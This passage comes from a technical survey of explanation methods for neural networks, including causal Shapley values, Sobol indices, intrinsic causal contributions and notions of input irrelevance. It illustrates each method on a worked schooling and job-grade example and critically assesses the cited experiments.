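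At u, setting schooling to 1 raises the average job grade to 0.8, just as observing it does. The causal scores therefore equal the conditional ones, 0.4 for schooling and 0.6 for job grade. This agreement depends on the direction of the arrow. If job grade caused schooling instead, setting schooling would leave job grade at its average of 0. Schooling would then add nothing in either order. In the table, the correlation is 0.8 in every row, and each cell gives the score of x3 followed by that of x4:

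| How the two are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling (x4) causes job grade (x3) | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Job grade causes schooling | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

Moving schooling (x4) from its average of 0 to 1 raises the expected score by 0.8, which is its total effect. Its causal score is 0.4 because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can be fixed, and schooling adds nothing in the half where job grade is fixed first.

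Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. When an input joins, they first insert its value while the other inputs keep their previous distribution, and then let that distribution change in response. The two parts always sum to the full score because the second step starts where the first ended. At u, the 0.6 for job grade is entirely direct and the 0.4 for schooling is entirely indirect.

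An asymmetric version counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives schooling 0.8 and job grade 0.2, so the root cause gets all the credit for the indirect effect. This version can be unstable. Suppose a network computes parity for two independent inputs and outputs 1. Each input gets a score of 1/4. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first input to the second, the first input's score falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2, although neither the data nor the network has changed.

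Heskes and colleagues trained a model based on decision trees to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December, both with temperatures of about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of the predictions to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October but mild for December. The asymmetric scores attributed most of the difference from the average to the season.

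Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal scores because people tend to explain events by comparing them with what is normal, but they did not test this preference on users. The scores also depend on the analyst's causal model of the world. If an arrow in that model points the wrong way, schooling's score changes from 0.4 to 0 even though the network is the same.

### Building the links into the network

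Reddy and colleagues put the causal links inside the network and train them together with the rest:

1. Draw a causal graph of the inputs from expert knowledge. A partial graph is enough, but the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes.
2. Add a trainable link from each input to every input it influences.
3. In the first phase of each training round, freeze these links and train the rest of the network on the recorded data.
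4. In the second phase, take only the inputs without known causes from the data and let the links calculate the others. Train the whole network, with a penalty for calculated inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

To measure an effect, they set one input, let the links update the inputs it influences, and calculate the average output with the Taylor formula that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for the ACE.

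The links leave out real-world noise. For x4 = 1, a link would give everyone a job grade of 0.8, although real grades vary around that value. This makes no difference when the score just adds the job grade. But if the score used the cube of the job grade, moving schooling from 0 to 1 would raise the score by 1.376 on average, while the calculation without noise would give 0.8³ = 0.512.

Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on four datasets. The table shows the average error against the true total effects, with the spread over repeated runs:

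| Method | Synthetic | Auto-MPG | Lung cancer | Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with links | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.33 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| ACE | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.09 ± 0.00 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.27 |
| Kancheti and colleagues' method | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.00 | 1.05 ± 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.71 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.00 | 0.32 ± 0.00 |

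In the synthetic data, W influences Z, both influence X, and the outcome is X³ + log(Z²) plus noise. W affects the outcome only through Z and X, so a method that measures direct effects should estimate its effect poorly. As expected, most of the new network's improvement over the ACE came from W, where the error fell from 0.09 to 0.04. When Reddy and colleagues removed the links, the error for W rose to 0.08. For Z, the ACE was slightly more accurate than the new network.

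The other results are harder to interpret. On the lung cancer data, the lead over causal Shapley values is 0.02, tiny compared with the spread of 0.33. The lead is clearer on the Sachs data, which describe interacting proteins. For Auto-MPG, a dataset on the fuel economy of 392 cars, nobody knows the true causal graph. Reddy and colleagues drew one themselves and asked the language model GPT-3.5 about each arrow, so the effects they treat as true are those of an assumed graph.

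The competing methods also estimate other quantities. The ACE measures a direct effect, Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between two outputs, and a causal Shapley value averages over cases in which other inputs are already fixed. An "error" of 0.26 for causal Shapley values therefore does not mean that the values are wrong by their own definition. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that causal Shapley values and causal effects differ, but still score both against the same standard.

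For indirect effects on the synthetic data, the only other method tested was causal Shapley values, and the new network performed about equally well, with an average error of 1.67 compared with 1.72. The new network did slightly worse on a second measure, which compares the shapes of the effect curves. The evidence that it learns the right indirect effects is therefore much weaker than the evidence on total effects.

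The method also produces a new network instead of explaining an existing one, and the new one may predict less well. On Auto-MPG, the prediction error was 0.013, compared with 0.008 after ordinary training. On the lung cancer and Sachs data, accuracy hardly changed.

Reddy and colleagues argue that a network can have indirect effects only if its architecture links the inputs. This is true of the network alone, but an analyst can keep the equations for the inputs in a separate program, as Loftus and colleagues do. For the test function f, the analyst sets schooling to a, draws job grades from 0.8·a + 0.6·noise and runs f without retraining it. The average score rises by 0.8·a.

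### Training a network to have known effects

Sometimes an expert already knows what an effect should look like. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of predicting body mass index. In data on very active runners, people who eat more may well be thinner, so a network could learn that calories reduce weight. It would then give wrong predictions for people who don't run. CREDO, their penalty on slopes that differ from those of the expert's curve, is meant to prevent this.

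The slope for a direct effect is the partial derivative, and the slope for a total effect is the total derivative, which also counts the response of the other inputs. In the test function, the total derivative for schooling is 0 + 1·0.8 = 0.8, where 0 is the slope for schooling itself, 1 is the slope for job grade and 0.8 is the response of job grade to schooling. Calculating the total derivative requires an equation for every input that responds, so Kancheti and colleagues can control only direct effects without a causal graph.

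Making an input's direct effect zero and making its total effect zero can require opposite changes to a network. The test function already gives schooling a direct effect of zero. To make the total effect zero too, the network would have to ignore job grade or subtract 0.8·x4 from the score. Subtracting that term gives schooling a direct effect of −0.8, so the network would penalise people for their schooling to offset their better jobs. Anyone who asks for a "fair" network has to decide which effect should be zero.

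Kancheti and colleagues tested the method on artificial vineyard data generated from known equations. The network predicted whether the grape yield would be better than average. In the equations, potassium and polyphenol content had no direct effect and only a small total effect. After ordinary training, their direct-effect curves were typically off by 0.216 and 0.273. With the penalty, both errors were 0.000, and accuracy fell only from 82.95% to 82.60%. In a separate run that controlled total effects, the errors fell from 0.303 and 0.325 to 0.016 and 0.008, and accuracy was 82.10%.

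These numbers show that the penalty works, but they measure nearly the same thing the network was trained to optimize. A better test is whether learning the right effects makes the network more accurate on data unlike its training data. When Kancheti and colleagues added strong noise to the Auto-MPG test data, accuracy was 79.74% with the penalty and 68.35% without it. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 79 cars, so the gain would be nine cars. With weak noise, the network without the penalty was slightly more accurate, and on the vineyard data the penalty improved accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

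The loss of accuracy can also be larger than in the vineyard example. For Boston house prices, Kancheti and colleagues required the predicted value to rise with the number of rooms and to fall with crime and high levels of nitric oxides. Accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 85.3%.

The method assumes that the expert is right, but the expert may know about a different effect from the one the penalty controls. Kancheti and colleagues required engine size to have a negative direct effect on fuel economy, whereas the ordinary network had learned nearly the opposite. Everyone knows that larger engines use more fuel, but that is the total effect, and part of it may pass through weight and horsepower, which are held fixed when measuring the direct effect. The total effect therefore doesn't settle the sign of the direct effect.

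In the Boston housing data, houses farther from the city's employment centres tend to cost more. Zhao and Hastie found that a random forest's predicted prices nevertheless fall as the distance grows when the other inputs are held fixed, mainly close to the centre. They suggest that people will pay to live near the centre, but that the drawbacks of urban districts, such as more crime, lower prices there. An expert who required prices to rise with distance would be right about the total effect but probably wrong about the direct effect.

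### When a model's effect is also an effect in the world

All these effects concern the network's output. An analyst can conclude that changing an input would change the real outcome only if the two conditions for Pearl's adjustment hold: the other inputs account for all the confounding, and none of them is an effect of the studied input. Zhao and Hastie add that the model must be close to the true relationship, including for the combinations of values over which the analyst averages.

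A model can predict very well and still fail these conditions. Zhao and Hastie recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the records because the hospital sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of this prediction would put them in danger.

Adding inputs does not always help. Suppose that talent and luck are unrelated, but either can make a person famous. Among famous people, the less talented will then tend to be luckier. A model that includes fame as an input can therefore learn a link between talent and luck that does not exist in the population. This is why Zhao and Hastie ask for a causal diagram rather than simply as many measurements as possible.

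Even with a suitable diagram, the model may be inaccurate. When Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of model to the Auto-MPG data, the models gave conflicting results on whether fuel economy rises or falls with acceleration. In the Boston data, predicted prices hardly changed as the concentration of nitric oxides rose to about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or some unmeasured difference between districts caused the drop. They recommend using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing these in an experiment or a carefully designed study.

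Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, offer a simpler rule. They switch an input from 0 to 1 in the model and average the change in the prediction. They argue that this average is nonzero if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that there are no unmeasured variables, no input is a consequence of the outcome, and the model gives exactly the right probabilities.

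Under these conditions, a nonzero average effect indicates a direct cause. An input that is not a direct cause adds no information once the direct causes are known, so an exact model will not respond to it. But a direct cause can also have an average effect of zero. If repayment followed the test function, x1 would be a direct cause of repayment, yet its positive and negative effects would average to zero. This would also be true if x1 could only be 0 or 1.

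Cheng and colleagues tested the rule on data simulated from random causal graphs, with logistic regressions and random forests as the models. When every variable was measured, the match between direct causes and inputs with a nonzero effect was usually well above 90%. The match fell to 80–86% when they hid two direct causes that had no measured stand-in. With six hidden causes, it fell to 69–74%, and the models' accuracy also fell.

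The published formula for this match must contain an error, because it could never give a value below 100%. The most likely correction gives the share of direct causes that the rule finds. If so, false alarms don't lower the score, so a rule that called every input a cause would score 100%.

When a direct cause is unmeasured, Cheng and colleagues also accept one of its other effects as a substitute. An example in their introduction shows why this is too lenient. Ice cream sales predict drownings but do not cause them. If hot weather causes both but is not measured, ice cream sales would count as a correct answer, even though banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

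Their example with car insurance data is more useful. A logistic regression and a random forest predicted the cost of a claim, both with an accuracy of 98.6%. In the logistic regression, the six largest average effects all belonged to direct causes, namely damage to the car and theft. The random forest also ranked the severity of the accident highly, although it is not a direct cause of the cost in the simulated data. Two equally accurate models can therefore suggest different causes, so test accuracy alone does not show that a model is close to the true relationship.

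Confounding can still occur when the claim is only about the network's output. Nothing confounds the effect of a single pixel, but people prefer explanations in terms of larger features, such as a wing or a boat. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails for such features. Photographs of boats usually contain water, for example, and a network may respond to the water. An analyst who labels only the boats would then overestimate their effect on the output.

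### CENNET

A method from December 2025 uses the search for direct causes to explain individual predictions. Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, call it CENNET. It works on the units in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier:

1. Record the activity of each unit on the training data, and sort the activities and the inputs into a few categories.
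2. For each unit, run a causal search algorithm. It keeps an input only if the link between the input and the unit remains after accounting for any set of other inputs.
3. For the case to be explained, take each value of the remaining inputs, and each combination of values up to a chosen size. Compare how probable the unit's activity is given that combination with how probable it is overall.
4. Multiply the logarithm of this ratio by the unit's contribution to the output, and add up the results over the units, leaving out negative logarithms.

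Suppose a unit is active in 20% of all cases but in 80% of cases with a certain combination of input values. The natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is about 1.39. If the unit contributes 2 to the output when active, it adds twice that logarithm, about 2.77, to the combination's score, apart from a constant. Scoring combinations is useful for functions such as parity, where no single input is very informative by itself.

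The search would remove schooling from an explanation of the test function, because schooling adds nothing once the job grade is known. However, the scores for the remaining inputs use observed frequencies rather than interventions. If a network used both schooling and job grade, the score for a high job grade would partly reflect the extra schooling that usually comes with it. Isozaki and colleagues also accept links due to a hidden common cause, and they mostly avoid calling the inputs they select "causes".

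CENNET was compared with four other methods, including SHAP and LIME, on data simulated from four expert-built causal models. Each of the ten tasks tested how highly a method ranked the direct causes of an outcome. CENNET ranked them highest in seven. In one weather task, the direct causes had an average rank of 1.4 with CENNET and 7.7 with SHAP. But in a task from a medical monitoring model, their average rank was 28 with CENNET and about 7 with LIME.

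The ranking uses the causes in the simulated world as the standard, but the networks may have learned to use other inputs. A method that correctly reported a network's reliance on a non-causal input would score lower. The causal search is also unnecessary for finding which inputs affect a hidden unit, because anyone with the trained network can set its inputs and measure the unit's response directly.

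## Shares of the output's variance

A network's output varies across a population because its inputs vary. Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. They need no baseline, and one of them can detect an input whose positive and negative effects cancel out when averaged.

### First-order and total indices

Suppose the inputs are independent. The first-order index of input i is the share of the variance that input i explains alone:

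Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, one averages the output at each value of Xi and measures how much this average varies. The total index also includes interactions with other inputs:

STi = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y)

The numerator of an input's total index is the output variance that would remain, on average, after fixing every other input. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) explain in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* that, when the inputs are independent, there is only one way to split a function into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair and so on, such that the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. An input's first-order index counts only the input's own part, while its total index counts every part that involves the input.

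If all four inputs of the test function f = x1·x2 + x3 are independent standard normals, the interaction x1·x2 and the term x3 each have a variance of 1. The output's variance is 2, so the first-order indices are (0, 0, 0.5, 0) and the total indices are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The total indices sum to 1.5 because the interaction is counted for both x1 and x2.

Like the average causal effect, the first-order index can miss an input whose effects cancel out across the population. With independent inputs, its numerator is the variance of the ACE curve over the population. The curve for x1 is flat, so the first-order index of x1 is 0. The total index of x1 is 0.5 because x1 changes the output for almost every individual. Neither index has a sign, so they can't show whether raising an input raises the output.

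For a real network, an analyst estimates both indices by sampling:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, A and B, with N rows each.
2. For input i, copy table A and replace column i with column i of table B. Call the result C.
3. Run the network on every row of the three tables.
4. For the total index, average the squared difference between the outputs for matching rows of A and C, halve it, and divide by the output's variance.
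5. For the first-order index, do the same with B and C, and subtract the result from 1.

Matching rows of A and C differ only in input i, so any difference in their outputs comes from that input. For x1, the output difference is (x1 − x1′)·x2, where x1′ comes from table B. The average squared difference is 2, half of that is 1, and dividing by the output's variance gives 0.5. With d inputs, the procedure takes N·(d + 2) runs, because each input has its own table C.

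### A bound from squared slopes

Backpropagation gives the derivatives for all inputs at once, so it would be convenient to use them instead. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, study an inequality that connects the two for independent inputs:

STi ≤ C · E[(∂f/∂xi)²] / Var(Y)

The expectation is the square of the root mean square sensitivity. The constant C depends only on the distribution of Xi. It is 1 for a standard normal input and (b − a)²/π² for an input spread uniformly between a and b.

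For x1 in the test function, the mean squared slope is E[X2²] = 1, so the bound is 1·1/2 = 0.5. This equals the total index because the output is linear in x1 for any fixed values of the other inputs. When the output is nonlinear in an input, the bound can exceed the total index. The function x1², for example, has a variance of 2 and a mean squared slope of 4, so the bound is 1·4/2 = 2, although no share can exceed 1.

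Small, rapid ripples in the function make the gap between the bound and the total index much wider. Adding 0.01·sin(100·x4) to the test function raises the total index of x4 from 0 to only 0.000025, but raises the bound to 0.25. A high mean squared slope therefore doesn't prove that an input contributes much variance, although a low one does prove that it contributes little. Roustant and colleagues recommend the bound for screening, for example to discard inputs whose bound is below 5%.

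Lamboni and colleagues tried the bound on a standard test function with 20 inputs, ten of which have some influence. The total index and the bound were both 0.029 for one input, but for another the total index was 0.165 and the bound was 7.981. Ranking the inputs by the bound would put that input first, although it has the third-largest total index, and would put an input with a total index of 0.055 second.

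Their calculation saved little computing time because they estimated each slope by changing one input at a time. This took 210,000 runs, compared with 220,000 for one round of total indices. With a neural network, backpropagation would save much more time, because it would need only one forward and one backward pass for each of the 10,000 sample points.

Weighting the squared slopes differently at different values of the input can tighten the bound. Lamboni and colleagues cite a result by Sobol and Kucherenko that a particular weighting gives the exact total index when the inputs are uniform and the function is linear in each of them. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a weighted inequality for other distributions.

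### Correlated inputs

In the population from the earlier sections, job grade (x3) and schooling (x4) have a correlation of 0.8. The output's variance is still 2, but the shares are now different. Given schooling, the expected output is 0.8·x4, which has a variance of 0.64. The first-order index of schooling is therefore 0.64/2 = 0.32, although the network does not use it.

The total index of schooling stays at 0, since schooling cannot change the output once the other inputs are fixed. The total index of job grade falls from 0.5 to 0.18, because fixing schooling leaves job grade with a variance of 0.36. So an input's total index can be smaller than its first-order index, which is impossible with independent inputs.

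Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, examine a remedy that uses the Shapley value. The method values each set of inputs by the share of variance the set explains. An input's score is the share it adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added, so the scores are never negative and always sum to 1. Schooling adds 0.32 if it comes before job grade and nothing if it comes after, so its score is the average, 0.16.

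| Share of variance | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, independent inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total, independent inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley effect, independent inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| First-order, correlated inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Total, correlated inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Shapley effect, correlated inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1 |

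Some researchers use the name "Shapley's joke" for the credit that the Shapley value gives to an input the model ignores. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) want to use the scores to decide which inputs a modeller can safely leave out, and this credit can make an unneeded input look important. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* replaces the Shapley value with another rule from game theory, which gives unequal weights to the orders in which inputs are added. Any input that adds nothing once the others are known then scores zero, and the scores still sum to 1.

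An input that adds nothing to the others can still play a part in the computation. If two inputs are always equal and the network uses only one, both have a total index of zero, because each determines the other. To find out which one the network uses, the analyst has to draw them independently.

### Sobol indices for image regions

An image has too many pixels for one table per input. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of inputs by dividing the image into an 11-by-11 grid. Each of the 121 regions gets a random number between 0 and 1 that determines how far its pixels fade towards black. These numbers are the inputs, and each region's score is its total index.

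The variance here comes from randomly fading a single picture, so the scores explain one prediction rather than a population. The inputs are independent because the program draws them independently. With 32 rows per table, one explanation takes 32·(121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. Fel and colleagues spread the sample points evenly instead of drawing them at random, so the estimates converge faster.

The first test measured how often the pixel with the highest Sobol score lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For the network ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, the rate was 89.6%, compared with 86.4% for RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks, and 90.4% for GradCAM. Always choosing the centre of the picture gave 69.6%. The Sobol scores took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2 seconds. GradCAM took 0.015 seconds, but it needs access to the network's internal activity.

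A second test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues turned pixels grey in order of their scores and tracked the network's score for the class. A lower result is better because it means that the score fell faster:

| Order of removal | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
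| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The Sobol scores did better than RISE on all four networks with half as many runs, but Integrated Gradients did better than the Sobol scores on three of the four. The Sobol scores are a clear improvement for someone who can only give a network images and read its outputs, but they offer little that gradients don't provide faster to someone who has the weights. With 492 runs instead of 3,936, the Sobol result for ResNet50V2 worsened to 0.151, compared with 0.140 for input times gradient.

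On film reviews, the Sobol results depended heavily on how many words the random masks removed. Fel and colleagues first removed each word with probability one half to calculate the total indices. Deleting words in the order of these indices gave a score of 0.662 for the language model BERT, where lower is better. Removing one word at a time and ranking the words by the effect gave 0.531. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527. A review with half its words missing often lacks the ones that decided the prediction, so the first indices measured the network's behaviour on texts quite unlike the original.

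The total index also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers a score. This can be a problem in pictures with several objects, where hiding a dog may change the score for "cat" as much as hiding the cat does. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a version that takes its sign from the effect of blacking out only that region. This version often located objects better in pictures with several kinds of object, but did worse in the deletion test on ImageNet, where pictures usually show one.

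Researchers studying fairness have also used certain Sobol indices to detect causal links between a sensitive attribute and an algorithm's output, according to Saha and colleagues.

### The intrinsic causal contribution

When inputs are correlated, a Sobol index cannot show where the variation began. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates the variation that a variable adds itself from the variation it inherits from its causes.

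They do this by rewriting every variable in terms of independent noises. In the test function, X1, X2 and X4 have no causes among the inputs, so each equals its own noise: N1, N2 and N4. Job grade is X3 = 0.8·N4 + 0.6·N3. Substituting these into the network gives

f = N1·N2 + 0.6·N3 + 0.8·N4

The intrinsic causal contribution of an input is the variance that its noise explains in addition to the noises already known. For a set I of known noises, it is

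Var(E[f | noises in I and Nj]) − Var(E[f | noises in I])

N3 always adds 0.6² = 0.36 and N4 always adds 0.8² = 0.64. Whichever of N1 and N2 comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over all the orders. The contributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.36, 0.64), which sum to the output's variance of 2.

Schooling contributes more than job grade, the input that the network uses. This correctly describes the population, because most of the variation in job grade comes from schooling, but it does not describe the network's computation. Job grade's contribution also differs from its total effect. Raising job grade by one unit raises the score by 1, but only 36% of the variance in job grade arises in job grade itself rather than coming from schooling.

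Janzing and colleagues justify the word "causal" with structure-preserving interventions. An experimenter looks at each person's schooling and assigns a new job grade of 0.8·x4 + 0.6·fresh noise, rather than giving everyone the same grade. Individual grades change, but the distribution of the variables across the population stays the same. Rathore (2025) points out in *Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems* that measuring ordinary causal effects breaks the existing links between variables, whereas measuring the intrinsic contribution leaves them in place.

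The contributions depend on the direction of the causal arrows. If job grade caused schooling, the data would look exactly the same, but all the variation in job grade would be its own, and the contributions of x3 and x4 would be 1 and 0.

Saha and colleagues prove that when the inputs are independent and have no arrows between them, the contributions reduce to Sobol indices, with each interaction shared equally among the inputs involved. As shares of the variance, these contributions are the Shapley effects from the table (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0).

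### All orders or causal orders

Janzing and colleagues average over every order in which the noises can become known. Saha and colleagues also propose averaging only over causal orders, in which causes come before their effects. In the test function, schooling must then come before job grade, which leaves 12 of the 24 orders. Both averages give the same contributions here because the noises of schooling and job grade do not interact.

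They can differ when causally linked inputs interact. Suppose the analyst draws an arrow from x1 to x2, even one of zero strength. x1 then comes first in every causal order and explains nothing alone, so the contributions of x1 and x2 change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). The average over all orders stays at (0.5, 0.5). Heskes and colleagues used a parity example to show the same instability in the asymmetric Shapley value.

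In return, causal orders require much less knowledge, since the analyst needs only the causal graph and the data. Once all the causes of an input are known, knowing its noise is equivalent to knowing the input, so ordinary conditional averages are enough. For the test function, schooling alone explains a variance of 0.64, and schooling and job grade together explain 1. Job grade's share is the difference, 0.36, which the analyst can compute without knowing the equation for job grade.

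Averaging over all orders also requires the average output for a given value of job grade's noise when schooling is unknown, and this average depends on the equation for job grade. Suppose that job grade (X3) is unrelated to schooling (X4) and that a network outputs job grade. One equation sets X3 equal to its noise, and another also flips the noise's sign whenever X4 is negative. Both equations produce the same data and the same response to any intervention on schooling. But the first gives all the output's variance to job grade, while the second gives half to schooling because, under that equation, neither variable's noise predicts the output without the other's.

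Saha and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by considering only equations in which an input rises with its own noise, which excludes the flipped version. They learn the equations with a causal normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that turns independent noises into realistic inputs by following the causal graph. They prove that if the true equations are smooth and reversible and the noises are independent, any two flows that exactly reproduce the observed distribution give the same contributions.

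Both averages assume that the graph is correct and that no hidden factor causes two of the inputs. If a hidden factor caused both schooling and job grade, an analyst would credit schooling with 0.64 or 0, depending on whether the arrow was drawn from schooling or towards it, and both figures would be wrong. The same problem arises in Saha and colleagues' motivating example, in which severely ill patients get more aggressive treatment and recover more slowly. The method can separate the effects of illness and treatment only if the data record how ill the patients were.

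### Saha and colleagues' experiments

Saha and colleagues trained a three-layer relu network on each of three datasets and compared the contributions with seven other global scores. Five of these each combined one method's scores for individual cases, using Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, SmoothGrad, SHAP or LIME. The other two were permutation importance and SP-LIME, which summarizes selected LIME explanations.

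To compare the methods, they kept each method's highest-ranked inputs, set the rest to zero and measured how much the network's output changed. They added up the changes for different numbers of kept inputs, so a lower total is better:

| Dataset | Cases | All orders | Causal orders | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.77 |
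| Auto-MPG (fuel economy) | 392 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 6.48 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 6,172 | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.48 | 18.29 |

The contributions did best on the two real datasets, though by a small margin. On the synthetic data, which have only three inputs, every method except SP-LIME scored the same. A low total is also poor evidence that the contributions are accurate, because setting an input to zero while the others stay the same shows what the network uses, whereas the contributions measure where the variation began. In the test function, for example, the contributions rank schooling first, yet keeping only schooling would discard the whole output.

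The synthetic data could have provided a better test, because their equations are known and the true contributions can be computed. Saha and colleagues instead judge the result by whether it looks plausible. The input W had a contribution close to zero in both averages, and Saha and colleagues expected this because W affects the outcome only through the other two inputs. But under their definition, such an input can still contribute substantially. Schooling also acts only through another input, and it contributes 0.64.

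The Auto-MPG contributions use the causal graph that Reddy and colleagues drew, so they are only as accurate as that assumed graph. The learned flows add uncertainty because the proof requires them to match the observed distribution exactly, and the measured distance between generated and real inputs was 0.56 for the synthetic data and 0.96 for each of the other datasets. Without a reference value, it is hard to tell how much this mismatch changes the scores.

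On COMPAS, averaging over causal orders ranked recidivism as the most important input, while averaging over all orders ranked it second. Most of the other methods gave little weight to recidivism and more to the number of prior offences. To investigate this, Saha and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of three inputs. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences. These differences are too small to decide between the rankings, and newly trained classifiers are weak evidence about the original network.

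## What a zero score and a high score each establish

An average causal effect (ACE) of zero cannot distinguish an input the network ignores from one whose positive and negative effects cancel. In the test function f = x1·x2 + x3, schooling (x4) and x1 both have an ACE of zero at every setting, but the network ignores schooling and uses x1 for nearly everyone.

The table below gives the results for the person u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1) and for the population in which schooling influences job grade (x3). It omits the causal index, which is calculated from a network's weights and so can't be calculated for a formula.

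| Index | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative at u | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output change if this entry changes slightly? |
| Input times gradient at u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | What would this entry contribute if the slope at u held all the way to zero? |
| Integrated Gradients at u, from zeros | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | How much of the rise from the baseline comes through this entry on a straight path? |
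| Root mean square sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | How steep is the output in this entry across the population? |
| ACE at u's value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | How far from the baseline is the average output if every form has this entry? |
| Total effect, from 0 to u's value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | How far does the average output move if the people themselves change? |
| Marginal Shapley value at u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | How much does entering this value add, averaged over orders? |
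| Conditional Shapley value at u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | How much does learning this value change the expected output? |
| Causal Shapley value at u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | How much does giving the person this value add? |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | What share of the variance does this input explain alone? |
| Total Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | What share remains once all the other inputs are known? |
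| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.16 | What share does this input explain, averaged over orders? |
| Intrinsic causal contribution (variance, total 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | How much of the variation starts with this input? |

Schooling gets a non-zero score on every index that includes either information or causal effects passing from schooling to job grade. The input x1 gets a zero in the three rows that average over x2 before comparing values of x1.

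### Kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues begin with the zero. For each notion of importance, they define what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant, much as a statistician states a null hypothesis before testing for an effect. Their definitions fall into three groups:

- Irrelevant to the function: the output does not change with the input anywhere. A weaker version requires this only near one point, and the weakest requires only a slope of zero at that point.
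- Irrelevant to prediction: the input alone carries no information about the outcome, or it carries none beyond the other inputs. A further version concerns a family of models, and requires that the best model without the input is as accurate as the best model with it.
- Irrelevant under intervention: the outcome has the same distribution whatever value somebody sets the input to.

The last definition is stricter than requiring an ACE of zero. Setting x1 to 3 instead of 0 leaves the average score at 0 but spreads the scores out, so x1 is relevant under intervention.

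An input can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another:

| Irrelevant | But relevant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At a point | Near that point | f = x² at x = 0 |
| Near a point | Elsewhere | Income in a network with an approval threshold, for someone far below it |
| To the function | To prediction alone, and under intervention on the person | Schooling in the test function |
| To prediction beyond the other inputs | To the function | ½·x1 + ½·x2, if x1 and x2 are always equal |
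| To prediction alone | To prediction beyond the other inputs | Either input of parity, for two fair coin tosses |
| To prediction beyond the other inputs | To the accuracy of a family of models | An input X2 = X1² when the outcome is X1² and the models are linear |
| To prediction beyond the other inputs | Under intervention | Schooling, once the job grade is known |
| Under intervention | To prediction alone | Being overweight, in the example where exercise protects the heart |

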